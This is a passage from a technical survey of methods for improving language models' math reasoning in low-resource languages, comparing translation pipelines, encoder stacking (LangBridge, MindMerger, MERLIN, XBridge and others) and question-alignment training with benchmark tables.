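| Tatar | 7.0 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| Catalan | 9.7 | 9.1 | −0.6 |
| Greek | 9.3 | 7.9 | −1.4 |
| Lower Sorbian | 5.9 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Hindi | 9.3 | 4.5 | −4.8 |
| Turkish | 9.7 | 4.0 | −5.7 |

Each score comes from a single run on 500 problems, so changes of less than a point mean little. The gain in Odia is larger, and Nemotron3-Nano-30B improved similarly, from 0.9 to 3.4. These models could barely read Odia without the translator. DeepSeek-V3.2 already read it well, and translation lowered its score from 9.2 to 4.1.

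The losses in Hindi and Turkish reflect this translator more than the method. Ministral-3-8B handled both languages about as well as German, so the translation must have removed or changed something the model needed. The translator was the smallest in its family, and NLLB-200 doesn't cover Chuvash or either Sorbian language. The experiment did not include back-translation with DeepL, Gemini or a specialised model.

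The paper is also unclear about which language the questions were translated into. It describes back-translation as returning each question to its original high-resource language, which would be Russian for Kazakh and Spanish for Catalan. But its worked example translates a Ukrainian question into English, although the Ukrainian test set came from Russian. For some languages, the experiment may therefore not have tested translation into English.

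The three closed models received only the base prompt, but their results suggest that translation would help them less. On the second-hardest level, GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% in four high-resource languages and 17.8% in the 18 added ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.8% and 29.6%. Because the gap for GPT-5.4 is only 0.8 points, even a perfect translator could hardly improve its score at that level.

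### Why the model can't repair a translation error

Suppose the translator makes one mistake in the problem about Janet's ducks and writes that she bakes four muffins, when the original says that she uses four eggs to bake muffins. The English sentence is fluent and plausible, but the model subtracts only the three breakfast eggs from 16 and multiplies the remaining 13 by $2, which gives $26 instead of $18.

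Every step in that solution is valid for the question the model received, so checking the arithmetic only confirms the wrong answer. Generating ten solutions and taking the most common answer doesn't help either, because all ten start from the same English sentence. To find the mistake, the model would need the Ukrainian text, which it doesn't have.

Hämmerl and colleagues give an example from their translation tests. A Ukrainian news sentence describes a tiny medical chip that ordinary inkjet printers can produce for about one US cent each. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, gave the price as about one dollar and translated the printers as X-ray machines. If a question asked for the cost of 500 chips, the answer would be $500 instead of $5. In its reasoning trace, the model had gone back and forth between "cent" and "dollar" without settling on either. The translation doesn't show this doubt,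 so a second model that received only the translation would treat the dollar price as fact.

If the pipeline gives the model the original question alongside the translation, as Kang and colleagues' did, the model can check the original when a number looks odd. This helps only if the model can read some of the original language.

A simple formula shows how accurate the translator has to be. Let q be the share of questions it translates correctly, a the model's accuracy on correct English questions and b its accuracy on badly translated ones. The accuracy of the whole pipeline is then:

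accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · b

If a bad translation always leads to a wrong answer, b is zero, and translation beats direct answering only when q is greater than d / a, where d is the model's accuracy on the original questions. The table applies this to the scores on PolyMath's easiest problems, with a set to the model's accuracy when it is given the correct English version.

| Model and language | Direct accuracy (d) | With correct English (a) | Share the translator must get right |
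|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B, Swahili | 73.3 | about 92 | about 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, German | 88.0 | 89.6 | 98% |

For Qwen3-4B, translating questions into English would still help in Swahili if the translator ruined half of them, but in German it would do more harm than good if the translator ruined 3%. The translation accuracy needed is somewhat lower than these figures imply, because some errors don't affect the answer, such as changing the kind of muffin in a question. Still, the same translator becomes less useful as the reasoning model improves, which is consistent with the fall in benefit from GPT-3 to PaLM in Telugu and with DeepSeek-V3.2's loss from translation in Odia.

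### How good translation is in 2026

Two studies from 2026 measured translation quality with round trips. A model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English versions. The judge doesn't need to know the other language, so the method works for languages with few professional translators.

Burkert and colleagues used 100 English sentences and 29 other languages. Three language models scored each round trip from 1 (the key meaning is gone) to 5 (it is fully preserved), where 4 means that the text lost only minor details. On a sample of 300 round trips, the average of the three models' scores correlated at 0.78 with the average of three professional linguists' scores. Four strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged between 4.33 and 4.51 on all the sentences, and between 3.96 and 4.22 on the hardest half.

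Quality depended heavily on how much text in a language is available on the web. A language's score had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. English makes up about 41% of those pages, and Fijian and Dzongkha about 0.0001% each. The disadvantage of low-resource languages has been shrinking with successive model releases.

The kinds of error a translator makes matter as much as its average quality. In one trial, a leading model translated new test sentences into seven languages, including Fijian and Kinyarwanda, and back. Numbers, dates, quantifiers and idioms survived almost perfectly. The model most consistently failed to preserve who did what. "She dismissed his concerns" could come back as "the concerns were dismissed", which leaves out both people. Word problems often depend on this kind of detail. If Anna gives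 Maria some of her apples and then eats two, the answer depends on who ate them. A strong translator is therefore unlikely to turn a cent into a dollar, but it may still lose track of the people in a problem.

Skorobogat and colleagues designed a harder test that translates each English text through four languages in turn and then back into English. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. A judge model deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. The table gives the percentage of 200 texts that passed. The first column averages three chains of well-resourced languages, and the South American chain includes Quechua and Guarani.

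| Model | High-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76.3 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | 61.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Each text goes through five translations and errors accumulate, so these figures understate the quality of a single translation. If every step were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, Gemini 3 Flash's 78.5% on the African chain would mean a success rate of about 95% per step, and Gemma-4-31B's 60% would mean about 90%. But the steps into and out of Hausa and Amharic are probably riskier than those involving Arabic.

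By that rough estimate, either model would translate Swahili questions well enough to help Qwen3-4B, and probably Qwen3-14B too. But the pass mark is lenient for mathematics, because a text with one major error loses only 5 points and passes easily, while one wrong quantity is enough to spoil a word problem. The texts were also abstracts, informal messages and passages with implied meanings rather than word problems, and they were originally written in English.

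Translating a question only requires the step into English, whereas a round trip also includes the step out of it. In both studies the same model translated in both directions, so the results don't show which direction caused an error. Burkert and colleagues also note that two errors can cancel out, so that a bad translation returns as good English.

Results are mixed on whether a model translates better if it reasons first. Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning reliably improved translation. Skorobogat and colleagues found that it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate on the two low-resource chains from 1.0% to 7.2% but lowered Gemma-4-31B's from 32.0% to 27.2%, and that several models did worse on informal text when they reasoned. For a pipeline that translates thousands of short questions, reasoning is therefore worth the extra tokens only if a trial in the language concerned shows a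 gain.

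## How can a multilingual encoder feed an English reasoning model?

A translation system's encoder turns a Swahili question into vectors before its decoder writes any English. Encoder stacking skips the written English and passes the vectors to the language model. Researchers borrowed the idea from models that handle images, in which a small network converts an image encoder's output into a form a language model can use. Nearly all the experiments use language models that solve a problem in a few lines rather than in a long trace. The most common is MetaMath, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on English math problems.

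### From the question to the answer

Suppose the encoder's tokenizer splits a Swahili question q into l tokens. The encoder outputs one vector of d₁ numbers for each token, and together these vectors form X, a table with l rows and d₁ columns:

X = Encoder(q)

The language model can't use X as it stands. Its own embeddings have a different length, d₂ (4,096 numbers in the 7B Llama 2), and its numbers have different meanings. The connector converts each row into a vector of length d₂:

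X̃ = Mapping(X)

The language model can now process X̃ as if it were the embeddings of l ordinary tokens, although no entry on its token list has these exact vectors. It writes its answer y one token at a time:

p(y | X̃) = p(y₁ | X̃) · p(y₂ | X̃, y₁) · p(y₃ | X̃, y₁, y₂) · …

During training, researchers pair each question with its correct English output, y, and adjust the connector to reduce −log p(y | X̃). They work out the adjustments by backpropagating through the language model, which stays frozen.

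The method depends on the encoder giving a Swahili question and its English version similar vectors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *MindMerger* by looking for the closest match to each Swahili text among 1,000 English ones. The closest match was the correct translation 97.8% of the time with vectors from the final layer of mT5-XL, an encoder from Google, and 0.2% of the time with those from the final layer of MetaMath. The English texts were about different things, so the test doesn't show whether the vectors distinguish texts that differ only in a detail, such as 25 oranges instead of 26.

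### LangBridge: training in English only

*LangBridge* (Yoon, Jang and colleagues, 2024) connects the encoder to the language model with a single matrix multiplication and one trainable vector that marks the end of the question. The encoder's mapped vectors replace the question's embeddings, so the language model never receives the Swahili tokens.

They trained the connector on 200,000 English examples and no other language. The encoder received an English problem, and the connector learned to convert its vectors into a form from which MetaMath would write the English solution. A Swahili question then produces vectors close to those of its English version, and the connector treats them in the same way. These are the MGSM scores for the 7B MetaMath:

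| Language | MetaMath alone | With LangBridge |
|---|---|---|
| English | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| German | 57.6 | 50.8 |
| Russian | 50.4 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 4.0 | 50.4 |
| Swahili | 6.4 | 43.2 |
| Telugu | 0.8 | 34.8 |

The Telugu result shows an advantage of encoder stacking over translate-training, because stacking can in principle reach any language the encoder knows. MathOctopus, a model of the same size trained on math problems in ten languages that did not include Telugu, also scored 0.8 in Telugu.

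The mathematical skill came from MetaMath, not from the 200,000 examples. When Yoon and colleagues trained BLOOM, a multilingual model of similar size, on the same examples, it averaged 16.7 over the 11 languages, compared with 48.8 for MetaMath with LangBridge.

The drawback is that scores fall in some languages the model already handles well. The German score fell by almost 7 points, and the English score of Llemma, another mathematical model, fell from 44.8 to 34.8. Yoon and colleagues suggest several causes without testing them. A model fluent in a language may interpret mapped vectors less well than its own embeddings. They also point to their training, which used shorter texts than the original models had seen and the same settings for every model. An operator could avoid the loss by bypassing the encoder for English and German, but would have to test each language to know when to bypass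 it.

Some outputs show that the vectors carry little information about which language a question is in. Given a Bengali question about sarcasm, one model listed the answer options in Chinese. Yoon and colleagues checked 178 solutions to questions of this type, where switches to another language were most common. Eight contained text in an unrelated language, such as Danish or Turkish, and seven contained Bengali. The Bengali text suggests that the model could sometimes still tell the original language from the vectors.

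### MindMerger: keeping the original question

A model that receives only mapped vectors can't use its own knowledge of the user's language, which may help even when that knowledge is weak. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model did better with the Chinese version of a problem than with the English one. In the problem, Sadie slept 8 hours on Monday, 2 hours less on each of the next two days, and an hour more than that on each remaining day of the week, for a total of 8 + 12 + 28 = 48 hours. The model correctly counted four remaining days when given the Chinese question, but only two when given the English one, which led it to answer 34.

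MindMerger therefore gives the model both versions. If T is the question's own embeddings, T = Embedding(q), the input is:

[bos; X̃; sep; T]

Here bos is the vector that marks the start of a text, and sep is a trainable vector that marks the boundary between the two versions. Huang and colleagues trained the two-layer connector in two stages and kept both the encoder and the language model frozen.

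In the mapping stage, the model translates a sentence into English from the input [bos; X̃; sep] alone. Leaving out T forces the model to rely on the encoder. The training data were 100,000 ordinary translation pairs per language. In the augmentation stage, the input also includes T, and the model writes an English solution to a problem in another language. This stage used 30,000 machine-translated math problems per language.

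Huang and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributes. The first column gives the average score for Bengali, Thai and Swahili, which they class as low-resource, and the second gives the average for the other seven languages.

| Version | Low-resource | High-resource | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 53.5 | 59.0 | 57.3 |
| No mapping stage | 39.1 | 57.3 | 51.8 |
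| No augmentation stage | 27.5 | 49.1 | 42.6 |
| No original question | 53.5 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| MetaMath alone | 6.1 | 52.3 | 38.4 |

Both training stages matter most in the low-resource languages. The row without the augmentation stage is perhaps the most surprising, because that version had learned only to translate sentences and still scored 21 points above MetaMath alone in these languages. This fits the evidence that misreading causes most of the errors there.

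With mT5-XL as the encoder, including the original question helped only in the high-resource languages, by about 2 points. With the encoder of M2M100-1.2B, a translation model from Meta, removing the question lowered scores by 3.0 points in the low-resource languages and 1.1 in the others. Huang and colleagues think that mT5-XL handles the low-resource languages so much better than MetaMath that giving MetaMath the original question adds nothing, whereas it still helps with the weaker M2M100 encoder.

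The amount of translated math data had a large effect. With no such data, the low-resource average was 27.5. It rose to 39.1 with 1,000 problems per language, 51.6 with 10,000 and 53.5 with 30,000, then fell to 51.9 with 40,000. The design of the connector mattered less, as long as it kept one vector for each token. A single layer averaged 55.3 over all ten languages and three layers averaged 56.4, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 2,500 questions. QFormer, a connector popular in image models, converts an input of any length into a fixed number of vectors. It averaged 22.8, worse than using no encoder.

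### Nine external models compared

Huang and colleagues also tried nine multilingual models as the encoder. When a model had both an encoder and a decoder, they used only the encoder, and the sizes below count only that part.

| External model | Kind | Weights (millions) | Low-resource | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | Decoder only | 1,418 | 18.5 | 44.4 |
| mBERT | Encoder only | 178 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
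| XLM-RoBERTa-large | Encoder only | 560 | 48.9 | 55.2 |
| mT5-large | Encoder of a general model | 564 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| mT5-XL | Encoder of a general model | 1,670 | 53.5 | 57.3 |
| M2M100-418M | Encoder of a translation model | 282 | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| M2M100-1.2B | Encoder of a translation model | 635 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | Encoder of a translation model | 766 | 50.3 | 56.2 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B | Encoder of a translation model | 1,733 | 52.5 | 57.2 |

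The kind of model mattered more than its size. The decoder mGPT did worst despite being one of the largest, probably because a decoder computes each token's vector from only the text before it, while an encoder uses the whole question. Encoders from translation models did well for their size, and the one from M2M100-418M matched XLM-RoBERTa-large with half as many weights.

### What a vector can keep that a translation drops

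A translator has to choose particular words, even when the source is ambiguous or the translator is uncertain. Swahili *anakimbia* means "he runs" or "she runs", and an English sentence must pick one. Similarly, the small model that was uncertain between "cent" and "dollar" still had to write one of them. An encoder's vector has thousands of numbers and can in principle represent both possibilities, so the language model can use the rest of the question to decide between them.

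Huang and colleagues tested this idea by changing which part of M2M100-1.2B supplied the vectors to the language model. Vectors from the encoder gave an average MGSM score of 56.3. When they instead had the decoder write an English translation and used its hidden states for that text, the score was 50.4. Using both sets of vectors gave 51.5. Generating the English text therefore lost information or introduced errors, and adding the encoder's vectors back recovered little of the difference.

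In another comparison, MetaMath received the original question along with a written translation from the same system, instead of the mapped vectors. It scored between 2.5 and 5.5 points lower, depending on the translation system. This is weaker evidence, because the version with vectors also had a connector trained on translated math problems.

The advantage of skipping the written translation may shrink, however, as translators improve. After the mapping stage, MetaMath can translate the mapped vectors into English, so its translations show how much of the meaning gets through. Huang and colleagues scored them with spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. MetaMath alone scored 1.8. With the encoder of M2M100-418M it scored 28.3, slightly above the full M2M100-418M system's 26.8. With the encoder of NLLB-200-3.3B, a stronger translator, it scored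 35.5, below the full NLLB system's 39.2. In that case the translator's own decoder got more out of the encoder's vectors than MetaMath did through a connector.

### LayAlign: using all of the encoder's layers

LangBridge and MindMerger use only the encoder's final layer. In *LayAlign*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier layers hold finer detail about individual words, so their design uses all the layers. It keeps MindMerger's input and adds a second route for the encoder's information to enter the model.

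The second route uses attention, the operation through which each token collects information from others. In self-attention the tokens of one text collect information from each other. In cross-attention they collect it from another source, here the encoder. For each layer i of the language model, a small network fᵢ blends the encoder's layers H₀ to Hₙ₋₁ into two tables, the keys Kᵢ and the values Vᵢ. Cross-attention uses the keys to decide which parts of the source are relevant and the values to supply the information:

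(Kᵢ, Vᵢ) = fᵢ(H₀, …, Hₙ₋₁)

output = SelfAttention(Zᵢ₋₁) + gᵢ · CrossAttention(Zᵢ₋₁, Kᵢ, Vᵢ)

Zᵢ₋₁ stands for the hidden states from the previous layer. The gate gᵢ is a single trainable number that starts at zero, so at first the language model behaves as if the second route did not exist. Without the gate, training failed to make progress. These are the results on MGSM with mT5-XL and MetaMath:

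| Version | Low-resource | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| No second route | 53.1 | 56.9 |
| No original question | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| No translation stage | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| No mapped vectors in the input | 15.9 | 44.1 |
| No math stage | 24.7 | 38.8 |

The second route adds about 2 points. The mapped vectors in the input still contribute most, since removing them lowered scores by 40 points in the low-resource languages.

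Ruan and colleagues also found out what happens when the math data are only in English, as in LangBridge:

| Version, English math data only | Low-resource | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| LangBridge | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| LayAlign without the original question | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| LayAlign with the original question | 5.3 | 38.1 |

With the original question in the input, the low-resource score fell to about that of MetaMath alone. In English training, the question's embeddings already contain everything the model needs, so it doesn't learn to use the encoder. Given a Swahili question, it still relies on the embeddings, which it can't interpret. Keeping the original question in the input therefore requires training on math problems in other languages, which in practice means machine-translated ones.

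### MERLIN: a gradual curriculum and a lightly adapted model

*MERLIN* (Uemura, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) changes MindMerger's training more than its architecture. It replaces the two stages with a three-step curriculum that moves from general to specific data, followed by a small adjustment to the language model itself. In every step the loss is −log p(target | input).

| Step | Input | Target | Examples per language | What changes |
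|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentences | [bos; X̃; sep] | English translation | 9,000 | Connector |
| Math questions | [bos; X̃; sep] | English version of the question | 3,000 | Connector |
| Solved problems | [bos; X̃; sep; T] | English solution | 3,000 | Connector |
| Light adaptation | [bos; X̃; sep; T] | English solution | 3,000 | Small additions to the language model |

The last step uses DoRA, a method that leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices added to some of them. The model can then adjust to the mapped vectors with a fraction of the computing resources that full training needs.

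The gains were largest in African languages. The table gives AfriMGSM scores for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with the encoder of a 600-million-weight NLLB model.

| Language | Gemma 2 alone | MindMerger | MERLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6 | 53.2 | 76.8 |
| Amharic | 26.4 | 45.2 | 59.2 |
| Yoruba | 13.6 | 34.8 | 54.0 |
| Ewe | 4.8 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Wolof | 3.6 | 21.2 | 26.0 |
| Oromo | 9.6 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
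| Average of 16 | 19.8 | 37.7 | 50.6 |

MERLIN's average is 12.9 points above MindMerger's, but the comparison has several limits. In Swahili, MindMerger did worse than Gemma 2 with no encoder, which suggests this version of MindMerger was not at its best. Its training included 3,000 translated math problems per language, while its designers used 30,000 and found that performance rose steeply up to about 10,000. MERLIN also had 18,000 training examples per language in total, compared with MindMerger's 12,000. When Uemura and colleagues gave both methods 12,000, MERLIN still led by 4.9 points on MGSM and 2.1 on MSVAMP, but they did not repeat that test on AfriMGSM. With a different pair of models (a MetaMath based on Mistral 7B, and AfriTeVa, an encoder for African languages), the AfriMGSM gain was only 3.8 points.

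Their ablation shows which steps produced the gain. Its averages include English and French as well as the 16 African languages, so they are slightly higher than those above.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| All four steps | 53.6 |
| No general sentences | 50.9 |
| No math questions | 52.5 |
| No solved problems for the connector | 27.7 |
| No light adaptation | 50.9 |
| Neither math questions nor light adaptation (MindMerger's recipe) | 39.6 |

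Removing either the math questions or the light adaptation lowers the score by less than 3 points, but removing both lowers it by 14. Each seems to provide most of the other's benefit, so a developer who can't change the language model could still get most of the gain by adding the math questions. The solved problems are indispensable because without them the connector is never trained on inputs that include the original question, and the light adaptation can't make up for that.

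### ST-Merge: weighting the two versions of the question

MindMerger weights the mapped vectors and the original question equally in every language, even though the model handles English well and Swahili badly. To test whether this matters, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual Reasoning via Steerable Model Merging*, first multiplied the mapped vectors by a number ω_A and the question's own embeddings by a number ω_B. They plotted the MGSM accuracy of many hand-picked combinations as a heat map.

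In the heat maps, English accuracy was highest when ω_A was fairly low, which suggests that the encoder's signal interferes with something the model already does well. Swahili accuracy peaked only when ω_A was high.

Their system, ST-Merge, sets the two numbers separately for each question. The question's embeddings first collect information from the mapped vectors through cross-attention. The system combines the result with a vector that identifies the language to form Z, and a small network turns Z into the two weights:

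[ω_A, ω_B] = 1 + tanh(MLP(Z))

input = [bos; ω_A · X̃; sep; ω_B · T]

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0 and 2. When both are 1, the input is the same as MindMerger's. These are the averages on MGSM, again with mT5-XL and MetaMath:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 60.0 |
| No language vector | 58.7 |
| No cross-attention | 58.6 |
| No learned weights | 56.9 |
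| Fixed weights of 1 | 57.0 |

Learning the weights instead of fixing them adds about 3 points, though in the published examples the learned weights stay close to 1. For a Swahili problem about a runner, ω_A was 1.12 and ω_B was 1.05. The model lost the fact that he runs 60 miles a week when the weights were fixed, but kept it and reached the right answer when they were learned, although both solutions confused hours with miles. For a Chinese problem about a carnival, ω_A was 0.98 and ω_B was 0.93, so the encoder counted for slightly more than the question's own embeddings even in a language the model reads fairly well. The model mistook sled rides for "ice cream" with fixed weights but got them right with learned ones.

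On a French problem about buying glasses, both versions understood the question and wrote the same steps, but the one with fixed weights calculated 16/2 × 8 as 80. Some of ST-Merge's gain may therefore come from small changes to uncertain calculations as well as from better understanding of the question. Li and colleagues tested mainly Llama 2 models, so it isn't clear how much newer models, which understand more languages well, would benefit.

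### XBridge: adding a decoder for the answer

In all these designs the language model answers in English, so a longer explanation still has to be translated at the end. *Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core* (Bu and Feng, 2026) applies the same idea to the output. Its system, XBridge, places a frozen language model between the encoder and the decoder of a translation model, NLLB-200-1.3B. The language model still generates English tokens, but the decoder works from their hidden states in the second-to-last layer instead of the finished text.

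The decoder expects vectors like those from its own encoder, so a second connector has to convert the language model's hidden states into that form. To train it, Bu and Feng pass the language model's English answer through the NLLB encoder, which gives the vectors the decoder would normally receive. The two sets of vectors differ in number because the two tokenizers split the text differently. Bu and Feng match them with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move a set of weights from one set of points to another:

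D = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · c(Hᵢ, H̃ⱼ), where Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = wᵢ

Hᵢ is the encoder's vector for its token i, H̃ⱼ is the mapped vector for the language model's token j, and c is their cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). Tᵢⱼ is how much of token i's weight wᵢ goes to token j, so one token can match several. Training reduces D together with the usual losses for the English text and the decoder's output.

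Training has three stages. The first teaches both connectors to translate, the second trains the input side on the task, and the third trains the output side. Bu and Feng found that results got much worse without the first stage, and somewhat worse when they combined the other two. Removing the optimal-transport loss mainly hurt output in other languages.

After the first stage, they measured translation from English with BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100:

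| Language model | Into Swahili, alone | Into Swahili, XBridge | Into Japanese, alone | Into Japanese, XBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 1.8 | 34.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 19.3 | 34.7 | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23-8B | 1.2 | 34.3 | 29.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 | 34.6 | 25.8 | 18.7 |

NLLB-200-1.3B by itself scored 36.3 into Swahili and 19.1 into Japanese. XBridge brings every language model close to NLLB's level, which greatly improves Swahili but worsens Japanese for the three models that already wrote it better than NLLB. An operator would do better to use the extra decoder only for languages the language model writes poorly.

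On MGSM, the decoder's solutions in other languages were about as accurate as the language model's English ones. XBridge also translated well in 41 languages not used in its training, with results close to NLLB's. The connector seems to learn a general conversion between the two models rather than a separate one for each language.

### What encoder stacking needs

The most basic requirement is an encoder that knows the language. Uemura and colleagues changed only the encoder in MERLIN and compared the AfriMGSM scores:

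| Language | NLLB (600M) | AfriTeVa | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 76.8 | 77.2 | 79.2 |
| Ewe | 41.2 | 11.6 | 28.4 |
| Wolof | 26.0 | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| Oromo | 32.0 | 51.2 | 42.8 |

The choice of encoder hardly matters in Swahili, but in Ewe the score with NLLB is more than three times the score with AfriTeVa. No encoder was best in every language, so developers have to compare several in the languages they need.

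The designs that followed LangBridge also need bilingual sentence pairs. MindMerger used 100,000 per language, but MERLIN used only 9,000. MERLIN's smallest trial, with 500 examples per language and stage, scored only about 3 points below its best on MGSM. Such pairs exist for many languages because translators and translation researchers have collected them for other purposes.

Math problems with solutions are harder to find, so all the designs that keep the original question train on machine translations of English problems. Encoder stacking answers questions without a written translation, but it still depends on a translator during training. The translator's mistakes enter the connector, where nobody can see them.

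Uemura and colleagues attribute MERLIN's weak results in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, to systematic mistranslations in the training data. Their pipeline accepted every machine-translated sentence without checking, including some with invented numbers. The ablation fits this explanation. MindMerger's recipe, which uses less translated math data, scored 40.0 in Oromo, compared with 32.0 for the full MERLIN curriculum.

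But the translated data can't be the whole explanation. MERLIN scored 51.2 in Oromo with the same training settings and AfriTeVa's encoder in place of NLLB's. NLLB's encoder probably represents Oromo poorly, and a larger NLLB model had translated the math questions, so the same weakness may have hurt both the translations and the encoder's output. Uemura and colleagues propose filtering the translated data. A script that checks whether both versions of a problem contain the same numbers would be an easy first step, although it wouldn't catch a sentence that confuses who gave the apples to whom.

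## How can the reasoning model itself be trained to align other languages with English?

Researchers can train the reasoning model's own weights, instead of adding an encoder, so that it gives the same solution to a question in Swahili as in English. This training can damage the model's existing abilities, which freezing its weights would preserve.

### Question alignment

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Question Translation Training for Better Multilingual Reasoning*, trained Llama 2 in two stages. In an example problem, Randy has 60 mango trees and 5 fewer than half as many coconut trees, and the task is to find how many trees he has in total.

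In the first stage, the model receives the question in another language and learns to write it in English. If xₗ is the question in language l and xₑ is the English version, training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

Σₗ log p_θ(xₑ | xₗ)

In the second stage, the model receives only English questions and learns to write English solutions. In this example, the solution is 60 / 2 = 30, then 30 − 5 = 25 and 60 + 25 = 85. Training starts from the weights of the first stage and maximises log p_θ(yₑ | xₑ), where yₑ is the solution. The model then answers a Swahili question directly with an English solution.

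The first stage used the questions from MGSM8KInstruct, about 8,000 per language. The second used 395,000 English problems with solutions, the same data that produced MetaMath. Zhu and colleagues compared the result with MathOctopus, a translate-training model that learned from both the questions and the translated solutions in MGSM8KInstruct. These are the MGSM scores for the 7B models:

| Language | English solutions only | Translate-training | Question alignment |
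|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 5.2 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Thai | 5.6 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| Bengali | 7.6 | 28.8 | 32.4 |
| Chinese | 45.2 | 38.4 | 48.4 |
| French | 56.8 | 43.6 | 56.8 |
| English | 65.5 | 52.4 | 68.0 |
| Average of ten | 38.4 | 40.0 | 49.6 |

With the 13B model, question alignment averaged 57.1 on MGSM and 62.6 on MSVAMP, which put it 11.3 and 16.1 points ahead of translate-training.

Much of that lead comes from the amount of English data. At 7B, question alignment was ahead by only 1.2 points in Swahili, but by 13.2 in French and 15.6 in English. Its English training set was about 50 times the size of GSM8K, the source of the translated data. When Zhu and colleagues used only GSM8K in the second stage, the average over the nine other languages was 26.3, compared with 38.6 for MathOctopus. Translated solutions therefore helped more when the set of problems was the same. Question alignment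 led because developers can add English solutions in bulk without translating them. Adding the translated solutions between the stages raised its average by another 2.1 points.

Questions are also easier to translate than solutions. The Spanish questions in MGSM8KInstruct scored 85.6 on an automatic quality measure, while the Spanish solutions scored 79.8. The Chinese translation of one solution left out the step that added up a girl's savings, so its last line no longer followed from the rest.

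### What the translation stage has to contain

Zhu and colleagues varied the first stage of the 7B model and kept the second the same:

| Translation data in the first stage | MGSM, nine languages other than English |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4 |
| Questions, into English | 47.6 |
| Questions, out of English | 36.2 |
| Solutions, into English | 46.4 |
| Solutions, out of English | 42.8 |
| FLORES sentences, into English | 36.3 |

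Translating questions out of English added almost nothing, probably because it trains the model to write Swahili rather than to read it. The FLORES result may have been weak because the sentences were off topic or because there were too few of them. A later test by the same group suggests that both matter, since more general text helped, but a smaller number of question pairs helped more. The average for Bengali and Swahili was 6.4 without a translation stage, 13.4 with 64,000 general sentence pairs and 23.4 with 400,000. It was 36.4 with 73,000 question pairs, and 39.6 with those and the 400,000 general pairs together.

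The order of the stages is critical. Reversing it reduced accuracy to about 2% in every language, including English, and the model tended to repeat the question in English. When both kinds of data were mixed in one stage, the model kept its English score of 68.0 but got only 3.7% right in the other languages, because it translated the questions instead of answering them.

### Wider tasks and larger models

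*The Power of Question Alignment in Multilingual Reasoning* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) kept the first stage and replaced the second. Some models learned to solve math problems by writing Python code, while others learned to answer common-sense questions from X-CSQA or classify sentence pairs from XNLI without intermediate steps. Question alignment improved the average score in the other languages on all these tasks.

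It also worked on other base models, as these MGSM averages over ten languages show:

| Base model | English solutions only | With question alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.8 | 63.0 |

The gain did not shrink with size, though the English score of the 70B model fell from 78.4 to 76.0. Training a model that large took 15 days on eight graphics processors for the second stage alone. The researchers therefore tried proxy-tuning, which leaves the large model unchanged and adjusts its predictions with two small ones:

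p(next token) ∝ p_large · p_small,tuned / p_small,untuned

The ratio is high for tokens that training made more likely in the small model. With Llama 2 13B as the small model, the untrained 70B model reached 61.8, almost as high as the 63.0 from full training. The method requires running three models at once, all with the same token list.

To see what had changed inside the 7B model, the researchers plotted the hidden state of the last token of each question. In the lowest layers, questions in different languages formed separate groups with or without question alignment. From the middle layers upward, the groups overlapped much more in the aligned model. Its solutions in different languages also shared more intermediate results.

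### Damage to models that already have skills to lose

The early successes all started from base models, which had no problem-solving training that the new data could overwrite. Results are much worse on models that have had such training. Huang, Lai and colleagues, whose own method is described below, applied question alignment to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its English MGSM score fell from 85.5 to 70.8 and its Swahili score from 13.2 to 6.4. Their second training stage used only GSM8K's short solutions, which probably lowered the scores further.

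Question alignment has also done damage outside mathematics. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMCoT*, tested models on a multilingual version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Question alignment lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B in 28 of 32 languages and that of Qwen2.5-7B in 31. Llama's English score fell from 57.2 to 38.3. English needs no alignment with itself, so that loss must come from the training itself.

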